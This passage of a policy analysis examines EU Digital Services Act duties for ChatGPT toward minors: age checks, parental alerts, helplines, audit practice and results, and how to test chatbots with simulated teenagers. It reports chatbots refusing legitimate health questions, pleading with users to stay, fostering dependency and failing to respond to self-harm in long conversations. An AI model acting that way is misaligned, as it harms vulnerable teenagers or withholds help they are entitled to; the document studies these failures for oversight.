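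Roeingh asks how to tell engagement from dependency, and how a provider can test for a harm that may take months to appear. Nobody has a good answer to the first question. For the second, a provider could start with behaviour visible in a transcript, such as a chatbot claiming it missed the user or pleading with them to stay. A ban on such lines would be easy to check, but a chatbot could comply with it and still become a lonely teenager's only confidant. Detecting that would require a study that follows teenagers over time.

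Turning off a chatbot's memory limits what it stores about a minor and makes the chatbot seem less like a friend. The Commission recommends that platforms turn off unnecessary tracking for minors by default, because most people never change their settings. OpenAI instead lets parents control memory, which protects only teenagers whose parents have linked accounts and use the setting.

Olaizola Rosenblat argues that a chatbot's memory feature counts as profiling under EU data protection law. If so, switching memory off and using temporary chats might satisfy Article 38, which requires very large services to offer recommendations without profiling. The chatbot would still adapt within a single conversation. Since memory can help a chatbot respond to an earlier mention of self-harm, a provider should test it with memory on and off, using scripted conversations spread over several days, before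 choosing a default.

### Parents, helplines and breaks

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, control its memory, and be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress, but cannot read the conversations. Snapchat has let parents stop My AI from replying to their children since 2024.

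These controls reach only families that use them. If parents had linked 15% of teenage accounts and the detector caught 70% of crises, parents would learn of about one crisis in ten. Many alerts would also be wrong, because crises are rare. OpenAI has said that trained staff review cases before it alerts a parent, which should remove some false alarms but takes time. The company disputes the Youth AI Safety Institute's criticism of the alerts. It could do much to settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take and what share prove correct.

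The Commission accepts parental controls only as an addition to other measures. It points out that they do not work for children who are in foster care or whose parents have separated or take no interest. It also wants minors to know when a parent has activated a control.

Crisis referral, which does not depend on parents, begins when a filter or the model itself detects a warning sign. The chatbot then offers a helpline or another source of help. The Commission recommends that platforms link directly to national services suited to the minor's age and location. In most EU countries, a child can call a helpline on 116 111, so a reply in Slovene that gave an American number would be a failed referral.

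The Youth AI Safety Institute counted referrals to helplines, which does not show whether young people use them. A provider could find out by comparing designs, such as a phone number in the text and a button that starts a chat with a counsellor, and asking the helplines how many young people arrived through each. The helplines would need enough staff to respond to the young people who contact them.

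Break reminders are the mildest measure. OpenAI says nearly half of the teenagers who saw one in ChatGPT stopped. If 40% would have stopped anyway, the reminder changed the behaviour of fewer than one in ten. OpenAI could measure the actual effect by withholding the reminder from a randomly chosen group for a few weeks, which would be ethically easier than most experiments on teenagers. The Commission wants time tools that actually deter minors from staying longer, so a reminder they can dismiss with one tap may fall short.

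Quiet hours are stricter, but they could cut off a teenager in the middle of a conversation about suicide. A service that locks at 11 p.m. should still show a helpline on the locked screen.

### Objections to the safeguards

Checking ages means collecting information about everyone, including adults. The EDPB (2025), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, welcomed most of the Commission's draft guidelines as clear and practical. The final guidelines adopt the board's position that providers should process only the age data they strictly need and should not use age checks to profile or track people.

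Behavioural prediction fits that position poorly because it is a kind of profiling, based on what people talk about and when. It is not more private than an app that reveals a single fact. OpenAI could reply that it already holds these data and that prediction is more convenient, since most users don't have to show a document. The Commission similarly warns that less accurate methods may process more personal data than accurate ones. OpenAI stops running the prediction on users who have verified their age, so people can end the profiling by providing a selfie or a document.

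The privacy objection can succeed in court. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s. The Council found that the ban disproportionately limited free expression, and also faulted the legislature for not providing privacy safeguards for the age checks it required. The ruling concerned a national statute, but a provider that closed a general chatbot to all teenagers would face a similar proportionality question under Article 35.

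Safeguards may also keep teenagers from information they need. A filter meant to reduce sexual content may block a 15-year-old's question about contraception, and one meant to avoid self-harm content may block a pupil's question about how to help a friend. If 9 million minors each asked two legitimate health questions a month, even a 5% refusal rate in the teenage version would leave 900,000 questions unanswered every month. This is a good argument against broad topic bans but a weak one against safeguards in general, because a model can explain contraception and still decline a sexual role play. The provider should test both kinds of request and report wrong refusals alongside harmful replies.

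Monitoring may deter teenagers from seeking help. A teenager who knows that ChatGPT might alert a parent may say nothing, in which case no alert is sent and the teenager isn't given a helpline number. The danger is greatest when the parent is the problem, for instance if a parent has hit the teenager or the teenager fears how a parent would react to their being gay. Keeping alerts secret would avoid deterring teenagers only until some of them found out. It would be better to tell teenagers in advance what triggers an alert, limit alerts to immediate danger, and let them name another trusted adult. Some would still stay silent. Nobody outside the companies knows how many, so providers should compare how often teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts in accounts that are linked to a parent's and accounts that aren't, while allowing for differences between the two groups of families.

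Strict rules may also drive teenagers to services with weaker rules. In Brewster and colleagues' tests, general assistants failed to respond appropriately 17% of the time and companion chatbots 78%. If new rules lowered the first figure to 10% but drove more than about one in ten teenagers to companion chatbots, teenagers as a group would receive more inappropriate replies than before. This break-even point is only a rough guide because the test was small and dates from 2025. Still, it suggests that providers should avoid restrictions that annoy many teenagers and protect few. It also strengthens the case for basic duties on small companion services, because supervising only the services teenagers leave would not protect them on the ones they move to.

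### When a regulator could call a measure effective

A measure is effective if it reduces harm to teenagers, or at least makes the chatbot's behavior toward them less harmful. The number of parents who have switched on a control does not show whether either has happened, and TikTok's figures on its user controls had the same weakness. The Commission's guidelines ask platforms to use metrics that track effectiveness over time, but let them choose which ones.

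A useful metric would combine how many minors a measure reaches with how much it helps them. In the parental alerts example, 15% of teenagers had linked accounts and the detector caught 70% of crises, so the alerts covered about 10% of all teenagers' crises. A change to the model that reached 90% of teenagers and prevented half of the bad replies they would otherwise receive would prevent 45% of all bad replies to teenagers. The 10% and 45% are not directly comparable, because an alert can bring help that a better reply cannot. But a provider that reported only the 70% would greatly overstate the alerts' importance. The calculation also has to include minors using adult accounts, or a provider could improve its result by detecting fewer of them.

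The provider should also set the target before it sees the result. In the invented assessment of self-harm conversations, ChatGPT failed 15-year-olds in 15% of long conversations. OpenAI could commit to lowering this to 10% within a year. It could also commit to refusing no more than 2% of legitimate health questions and to not letting results get worse in any EU language it can measure. The Commission could then check a specific promise instead of a general claim that safeguards exist.

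Even that check needs a large sample. If clinicians graded 400 conversations each year, a real fall from 15% to 10% would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. With about 700 a year, it would be significant roughly 80% of the time. For Maltese and other languages with few speakers, the provider could not realistically collect enough real conversations and would have to rely on scripted ones.

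The DSA initially lets each provider choose how to measure whether its safeguards work, so a company can pick the measure that suits it. The Commission could limit that choice without new legislation by issuing Article 35 guidelines on chatbots and minors. The guidelines could require error rates for age checks by age group, the share of minors each safeguard reaches, and a comparison with similar users who did not have the safeguard. A fixed pass mark would be harder to justify, because the tests are still new and a provider could train its model to pass them. Common metrics would at least let the Commission compare chatbots with each other and over time.

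## How the independent audit works and what it has found

The yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA covers every due diligence duty that applies to the service and any commitments the provider has made under the DSA's codes of conduct. ChatGPT's auditor will examine the protection of teenagers mainly under Articles 34 and 35, because Article 28 does not apply to ChatGPT as a search engine.

### Who may audit, and what they may see

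Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars a firm from auditing a provider if it has sold that provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. The auditor must also promise not to sell the provider such services for 12 months after the audit. It may not audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

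*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) allows a firm to serve as auditor if it also audits the provider's accounts, but not if it has tested the provider's moderation system even once in the 12 months before the audit. This could exclude some of the specialists who know ChatGPT best, because OpenAI pays outsiders to test its models. An accounting firm may subcontract technical work, but the subcontractors must meet the same independence rules.

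Before the audit starts, the provider must hand over a description of its internal controls, its measurements and benchmarks, and an explanation of its algorithms. It must then give the auditor access to staff, premises, test environments and all necessary data, including personal data. ChatGPT's auditor could therefore examine records of real conversations and the error rates of OpenAI's age prediction, which outside researchers have not seen. The provider may not use the contract to influence the auditor's methods, and the auditor must attach the contract to its report.

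### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

The auditor judges each duty separately, with "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. A conclusion of "positive with comments" means the provider counts as compliant, but the auditor recommends improvements or criticises the provider's benchmarks. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance, it must explain why.

The auditor first estimates the audit risk, which is the risk that it will reach a wrong conclusion. This has three components:

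- **Inherent risk** is the risk that the provider breaks a duty because of the nature of the service, its users or the duty itself.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the provider's own checks fail to catch an error or omission in the information it gives the auditor.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses the error as well.

Accountants often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the overall audit risk, though the regulation does not require this. If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, an auditor aiming for an overall risk of 5% can accept a detection risk of 25%. If the provider's checks are worse and the control risk is 80%, the auditor has to do more work to bring the detection risk down to 12.5%.

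The auditor gathers evidence in two main ways. A "substantive analytical procedure" examines existing information, such as logs or documents, to infer whether the provider complied. A "test" involves measurements or experiments, such as sending prompts to a chatbot. Every audit must include tests of the provider's internal controls and an analysis of compliance with each duty. Direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, are required only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

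ChatGPT's auditor would find it hard to claim to have no reasonable doubt, because the regulation treats reports by the European Board for Digital Services as a possible source of such doubt. The Board has already listed chatbots' possible effects on minors' mental well-being as a concern. The regulation also mentions chat functions based on large language models. Under its rules, auditors are to examine the provider's controls first and, if those are weak or inconclusive, combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments.

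The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, beyond which an error would change its conclusion. Suppose OpenAI reported that ChatGPT failed in 15% of sampled conversations about self-harm. If the auditor checked the same sample and found 16%, the difference would probably not matter, but 25% would cast doubt on the whole assessment. The auditor must state its threshold in the report and justify its sample, which should represent minors where appropriate.

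Under the special rules for Articles 34 and 35, the auditor must analyse whether the provider properly identified its risks, including regional and linguistic differences, and properly judged their probability and severity. The auditor also checks whether the provider tested its assumptions with the groups most affected and correctly identified the new functions that needed an assessment before launch. For each safeguard, the auditor compares how the provider dealt with the risk before and after introducing the safeguard, and judges whether the safeguard is effective.

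Finally, the auditor combines its conclusions into an overall opinion on the DSA duties. A single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative.

### When ChatGPT's first audit is due

The first audited period starts when the extra duties take effect, and the auditor must complete its report within a year of that date. If the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August 2026, the day it announced the decision, the deadlines are as follows.

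| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Extra duties begin and the first risk assessment is due | 31 December 2026 |
| Auditor completes its report | 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI responds to any recommendations | 31 January 2028 |
| OpenAI publishes the reports | 31 March 2028 |

The audit deadlines for the first 19 designated services ranged from 28 August to 4 September 2024 because the providers had acknowledged receipt of their designations on different days.

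The audit may not cover the whole first year, because the auditor needs time to write its report. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok covered August 2023 to June 2024. But X's published report covered a full year, to 23 August 2024 (X, 2024). If OpenAI's auditor ends the audit period early, a model launched in December 2027 will fall into the second audit.

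OpenAI might never have to publish its first risk assessment. In its questions and answers on audit reports, the European Commission explains that providers designated in April 2023 had to publish their 2024 assessments with their first audits, but were only encouraged to publish those from 2023. By the same logic, OpenAI could publish its second assessment in 2028 and keep the first private. However, the Commission also writes there that providers should publish any assessments that are not yet public, including those made before launching a new function, so its position is not entirely clear.

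Providers may remove confidential information and details that could harm users or the security of the service. The Commission wants these redactions to be exceptional and visible, for example as blacked-out text, and providers must justify each one to the regulators. A provider cannot declare a whole risk assessment confidential.

### Results of the first three rounds

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) has the most complete count of the results. As one of the auditors, KPMG has an interest in how the system looks, but its figures do not make the audited companies look good. The 2024 totals below are calculated from its percentages.

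| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The negative overall opinions mostly reflect the rule that failing a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor checked 60 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 98% of services would receive a negative overall opinion. The results for individual duties are more useful, but they look better than they should. Each year's three percentages add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

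The number of negative conclusions is also a poor guide to how dangerous a service is for teenagers. In 2025, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, while the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion. Part of this contrast comes from the counting method, because the auditors of both services gave one opinion per article and KPMG counted it for every duty in that article. A service can also fail many duties because of late notifications or missing documents, which have little to do with how it affects teenagers.

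The third round is still incomplete. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir reported that some services had yet to publish their documents. In this round, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

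This round also has a wider scope. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors now check commitments under the code of conduct on disinformation if the provider has signed it. Platforms may use the Commission's guidelines on minors as a benchmark and explain any departures from them, and auditors can challenge those explanations.

### What auditors concluded on minors and systemic risks

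According to KPMG's figures, auditors in 2025 were much less critical of risk assessments than of simpler duties. The last row of the table covers the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the service decided and how they can challenge the decision.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
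| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people of decisions, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

On minors, auditors mainly told pornography sites and online marketplaces to improve their age checks. For several social networks, they reached no conclusion because the Commission was investigating. The audits were therefore least informative about some of the services that teenagers use most. Auditors also often asked providers to document their risk assessments better, particularly how they assess new products.

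Some positive conclusions in the individual reports rested on little evidence. Solarova and colleagues compared how the first-round auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked three kinds of duty, including the ban on profiling-based advertising to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.

EY stated that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorted minors from adults correctly. It gave no error rates and did not explain how it had checked. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age users had entered as enough for reasonable certainty. Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, so it met the duty towards minors who had given their true age. The audit could not show how many minors had registered as adults and still saw advertisements.

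KPMG was more candid about TikTok, writing that it could not determine whether changing the recommendation settings had worked properly throughout the audit period because it did not have evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims that the report did not support with figures. They read only the public versions, so the evidence may be in confidential annexes. But if auditors who admit gaps give worse opinions than those who do not mention them, providers have a reason to prefer auditors who leave the gaps out.

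Auditors have been just as cautious about the duty to assess risks before a launch. Albert reports that the first auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when such an assessment is necessary. They did not name any feature that the companies should have assessed. Naming one would have required them to decide what "critical impact" means.

### The auditor as the provider's choice

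X's first auditor was FTI, the firm that later rejected Pornhub's reasoning. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. According to Albert, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have assessed data-related risks separately but did not provide that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard when it could also create risks.

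X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, that it was unclear what the duties meant, and that the Commission might later contradict FTI. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO reached no negative conclusion on any duty that year but still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. That result is hard to reconcile with the delegated regulation, which bases a negative opinion on at least one negative conclusion.

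Providers may legally change auditors, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Article 37 does not require providers to explain a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider wanted a new perspective or a more lenient auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives.

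Auditors do criticise the providers that pay them. They reached negative conclusions on 43% of services for failing to notify people properly, but on only 5% for their risk assessments. The main reason for the gap is probably that auditors can easily prove a notification was late, while there is no agreed standard for a good risk assessment. However, vague duties also make it easier for an auditor to give a client the benefit of the doubt.

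### Benchmarks and procedure

The first-round auditors mostly avoided interpreting the law. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) uses Facebook's audit as its main example. For its standards, EY, Facebook's auditor, copied the text of each duty and added Meta's own definition where one existed. For example, Meta defined acting "without undue delay" on certain complaints as acting within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms.

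EY can point to the delegated regulation, which requires auditors to base their criteria on the provider's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can only mean compatible ways of measuring, since Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA and not with a company's reading of it. The regulation supports his view, because it provides for "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation" of some duties and allows auditors to criticise the benchmarks they receive. A contract that rules out interpretation from the start is hard to reconcile with either provision.

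The problem would be severe for ChatGPT. If an auditor adopted OpenAI's standard for conversations about self-harm, it could confirm the 91% success rate the company reported in 2025 without asking whether the standard was strict enough or whether a 9% failure rate was acceptable.

Holznagel also criticises auditors for checking procedures instead of results. In the audit of YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind each risk score, but it is unclear whether it questioned those scores or formed its own view of the risks. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms may not work as intended or may contain bias. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. If an auditor made such a statement about a chatbot, it would give no assurance on the model that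 writes every reply.

The auditors' methods partly explain this. Solarova and colleagues trace them to an international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, and to financial auditing, in which auditors inspect documents, interview managers, and watch or repeat a process. These methods work well for controls that change only when someone deliberately changes them, but less well for a recommender system that keeps learning from new data.

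Auditors could judge substance under the current rules, since the delegated regulation tells them to assess whether safeguards are effective. Some have examined design. KPMG reports that in 2025 one auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion under the ban on manipulative design, partly because of its infinite scroll. KPMG also takes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 as a sign that auditors and providers need further guidance. It is fair to ask for more guidance, but the lack of it does not explain why an auditor would leave out the error rate of an age check it had already tested.

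### No conclusion during an investigation

EY skipped 14 provisions in its first audit of Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risks and minors, because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. Both firms belong to the European Contact Group, an industry association whose guidance advises auditors not to reach a conclusion in many such cases. The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal claims if the Commission later contradicts them.

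The DSA partly supports the auditors, since it allows them to explain why they could not audit something. But EY confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not withheld the missing evidence. Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 exempts duties under investigation and that FTI reached conclusions about X in the same situation. An auditor could limit its conclusion to the evidence it had seen and mention the investigation, because reasonable assurance does not require certainty that nothing else will be found.

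Under this practice, a Commission investigation into how ChatGPT treats teenagers could perversely lead OpenAI's auditor to stop reporting on that question, possibly for years if the case went to court. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice, according to Albert.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

Auditors mostly gave no opinion on the risk assessments that the Commission later faulted, so the audits did not work as an early warning.

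| Service | First audit conclusion on systemic risks | What the Commission did later |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | None, because of an investigation | Fined it €550 million in July 2026 |
| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | Fined it €200 million in May 2026 |
| TikTok | None, because of an investigation | Provisional findings in February and November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | None, because of an investigation | Provisional findings in July and December 2026 |
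| X | Negative on several points | Still investigating |

This comparison shows that the public learned nothing from the first audits about the risk assessments that turned out to matter most. It does not prove that the auditors would have missed the faults, because in most of these cases the Commission had started investigating first. In the one case where an auditor criticised the risk assessment, the Commission has not yet decided whether the auditor was right. The €120 million fine X received in December 2025 concerned transparency.

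When EY checked Meta's advertising, it accepted the ages that users had stated. The Commission later found provisionally, under a different duty, that Meta does not effectively enforce its minimum age. If many children lie about their age, EY's standard was too weak to protect them.

In May 2025, the Commission opened proceedings against Stripchat, Pornhub and two other pornography sites over the protection of minors. In that year's audits, auditors gave Stripchat a fully positive opinion and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. Either the two sites protected minors very differently or their auditors applied different standards, and it is impossible to tell which from the opinions alone.

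### Proposals for shared standards

Holznagel wants auditors to stop skipping duties, state how they interpret the law, test services more seriously and consult outside experts. The Commission can already push for this by treating a poor audit as the provider's breach of Article 37, questioning whether an auditor has the required expertise, supporting voluntary audit standards, or revising the delegated regulation. Action against providers would probably work fastest, because they choose the auditors and write the contracts.

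Common scenarios would make audits easier to compare. In 2023, *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a response to the draft rules by the German think tank SNV, proposed "risk scenarios" as a standard way to describe systemic risks. SNV also wanted auditors to consult affected groups, but criticized the use of numerical metrics for probability and severity. For chatbots, a common scenario could be a 15-year-old who mentions self-harm late in a long conversation. Every auditor could then examine the same situation, even if providers disagreed about how to score it.

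The decision tree by Sekwenz and colleagues is a more detailed attempt. For each possible interference with a fundamental right, the assessor records whether it is justified and proportionate, and how severe its consequences are. An auditor can then check each judgment and identify any it disagrees with, instead of receiving only a final score.

Sekwenz and colleagues designed the tool to fit the delegated regulation. Assessors must set a materiality threshold for each kind of risk and, where relevant, for people in a vulnerable position, and they must show that their samples suit both. This would prevent a good average from hiding bad results for a small group. If a chatbot failed in 2% of all conversations but in 15% of those with teenagers who mention self-harm, an assessor using only a single threshold of 5% would miss the problem that a separate threshold for these teenagers would reveal.

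The tool has not yet been shown to improve real audits. The researchers tested it on two invented users in expert workshops. Different assessors may still answer the same question differently. The tool also covers only fundamental rights, so auditors of ChatGPT would need an additional method for effects on minors and mental well-being, which Article 34 lists separately.

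## What an audit of a chatbot would have to test

An auditor of a social network can draw posts from the company's database and check how the company dealt with each one. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doing Audits Right?* that DSA audits should use such samples, taken before moderation to show what people upload and after it to show what other users see. OpenAI also stores conversations, but they contain only what ChatGPT has already written, often with an older model. To test how the chatbot would answer a teenager now, the auditor also has to hold new conversations with it.

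| What an audit of posts can assume | What is different about a chatbot | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The content already exists | The model writes each reply on request | Test accounts that hold conversations |
| One check per item is enough | The same prompt can get different replies | Repeated runs |
| Most content stays the same after an update | A new model changes every reply at once | Results tied to a version |
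| A single item can show the harm | Harm can build up over many exchanges | Long conversations, some spread over days |
| People post enough in each language to fill a sample | Sensitive conversations are rare in small languages | Scripted tests in every language |

### Test accounts and simulated teenagers

The auditor should test ChatGPT with accounts that differ in whatever changes its behaviour towards a user. A small set might have eight types of account, for users aged 13, 15 and 17 and a 15-year-old registered as an adult, each with memory on and off. Testing parental controls or different countries would add more. At least some of the accounts should be unknown to OpenAI, for the same reason that the Commission used mystery shoppers on Temu.

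Auditors also have to test the product that teenagers use. Most researchers test models through the API, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that API results can mislead. They took 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience and continued each for 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window and through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and behaviour was worse in the chat window. Fourteen conversations for each model and interface is a small sample, and none involved a teenager, but the opposite results suggest that auditors cannot correct API results by a fixed amount.

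Research assistants copied the messages into the chat window by hand, which would be too slow for a large audit. Auditors have a right to use the provider's test environments, so OpenAI could give them automated access to a full copy of ChatGPT, including its filters, memory and settings for teenagers. Auditors could then repeat a few hundred of the conversations in the public app to check that the copy behaves the same way.

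Software would have to play the teenager in most of these conversations. Mock and colleagues gave a language model a profile, an opening message and a list of facts to reveal at set points, all based on scenarios by clinicians. The model worded its own replies to the chatbot. When the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the simulated teenager. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could measure how much the reaction affected what followed.

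It is less certain that simulated teenagers write like real ones. Clinicians rated Mock and colleagues' simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated a suicide-safety test called VERA-MH, clinicians typically rated the simulated users' writing style 3 out of 5. *VERA-MH* (2026) also warns that clinicians may be a poor standard of comparison, because they know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. It is also difficult to make simulated users sound their age. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which simulated children aged 7 to 11, annotators found 70 of the 100 messages they checked clearly childlike.

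An auditor could do better by comparing simulated messages with real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists eight features to compare, including the emotions users express, the personal details they reveal, message length and typing errors. OpenAI could calculate averages for real teenage users without showing anyone their conversations. If real 15-year-olds averaged 12 words a message and the simulated ones 30, the auditor would know that the simulator needed work.

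### Repeats, versions, long conversations and languages

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single test of whether a model refused a harmful request matched the result of repeated tests 92.5% of the time, and it recommends testing each prompt at least three times. The models in the study were much smaller than those behind ChatGPT, so the figure may not apply to ChatGPT.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine well-known chatbots by running 30 types of simulated user three times with each, for 810 conversations in total. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent scores, a single run reached 0.75 and the average of three runs reached 0.9. Three runs are therefore enough to compare chatbots' average behaviour, but too few to find rare failures reliably. There is a 94% chance that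 three runs would miss a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 50.

The auditor also has to know which version produced a result. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model, under the same name, two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A model's name is not enough to identify a version, so the auditor should also record the date, standing instructions, filters and memory settings.

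If OpenAI replaced its default model four times in a year, tests in November would reveal little about the replies teenagers got in March. The auditor could run tests throughout the year, or OpenAI could preserve working copies of old versions. Those copies could not search the web as it was in March, so answers based on search may differ.

Some failures appear only in long conversations. In one scenario in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a lonely retiree gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth exchange, while the newer GPT-5-mini stayed at 9.87. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that worrying behaviour increased as conversations went on, though part of that increase may have occurred because they instructed the simulated user to keep trying to provoke a failure.

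*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) presents a Chinese test set for adolescent safety, with 715 single messages and 100 conversations of four exchanges. Of the 13 models tested, different ones did best on single messages and in conversations, so ranking chatbots by single replies is evidently unsafe. Even the model that did best in conversations partly or clearly assisted a risk, which earns a negative score, in 60% of those where the user first built a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. That percentage is rough, because the design implies only ten such conversations.

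An auditor would need tests that last for days to assess how a chatbot's memory affects its responses. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) put 15 models through the same scripted 30-day conversation and recorded the day each began to treat the user's beliefs as a clinical problem. An auditor could adapt this by having a simulated 15-year-old mention self-harm, ask only about homework for a week, and then open a new chat late at night to ask how to hide a scar. The auditor would run the script once with memory on and once with it off.

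Evidence is thinnest on how chatbots perform across languages. Mock and colleagues leave multilingual conversations to future work, and a Chinese test set cannot show whether a chatbot protects teenagers equally well in Danish and Greek. A youth worker or clinician who speaks the language would have to adapt each English script, not just translate it, because slang, school systems and helplines differ.

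### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations of a certain kind. If an auditor runs *n* independent tests, the chance that the chatbot passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The highest rate the auditor can't rule out is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the exact limit the Clopper–Pearson bound, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) contains a proof that it holds.

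| Conversations without a failure | Failure rate that the auditor can rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million |

To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an audit would therefore need 72,000 conversations for one scenario and one version of the chatbot. Testing ten scenarios on four versions a year would take about 2.9 million. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations, or about nine per scenario for each combination of model and instructions.

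The estimate of 72,000 conversations is optimistic. With a separate test at 95% confidence in each of 24 languages, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every language would have a 71% chance of passing at least one test by luck. An auditor would need about 148,000 conversations to be 95% confident about all the languages together. Even for a single language tested at 95% confidence, one failure would raise the number of conversations needed to support the same limit on the failure rate from 3,000 to about 4,750.

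Requiring a perfect score can also fail a chatbot that meets the safety standard. A chatbot that failed once in 2,000 conversations on average would have half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a failure. The auditor should therefore decide before testing how many failures to allow and how many conversations to add if it finds one.

The formula assumes independent tests, but *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's outputs are not always independent. Repeating one script 3,000 times would reveal little about the range of conversations teenagers have with the chatbot. If the auditor ran 300 scripts ten times each, and runs of the same script were as similar as the repeats in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the 3,000 conversations would be equivalent to about 390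 independent ones under the usual correction for clustered samples. The limit would then rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 130. New scripts are therefore more useful than repeat runs, but people have to write them.

Chatbots do not yet need such large tests. The lowest failure rate in the worked assessment of self-harm conversations was 13%, and at that rate an auditor who ran 30 conversations would find at least one failure 98% of the time. An auditor could start with 30 conversations in each language, or 720 in all, and continue only in languages where no failures appeared. If a chatbot fails in about 15% of conversations, an auditor would need about 550 conversations to measure the rate to within three percentage points.

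### Who grades the replies, and what it costs

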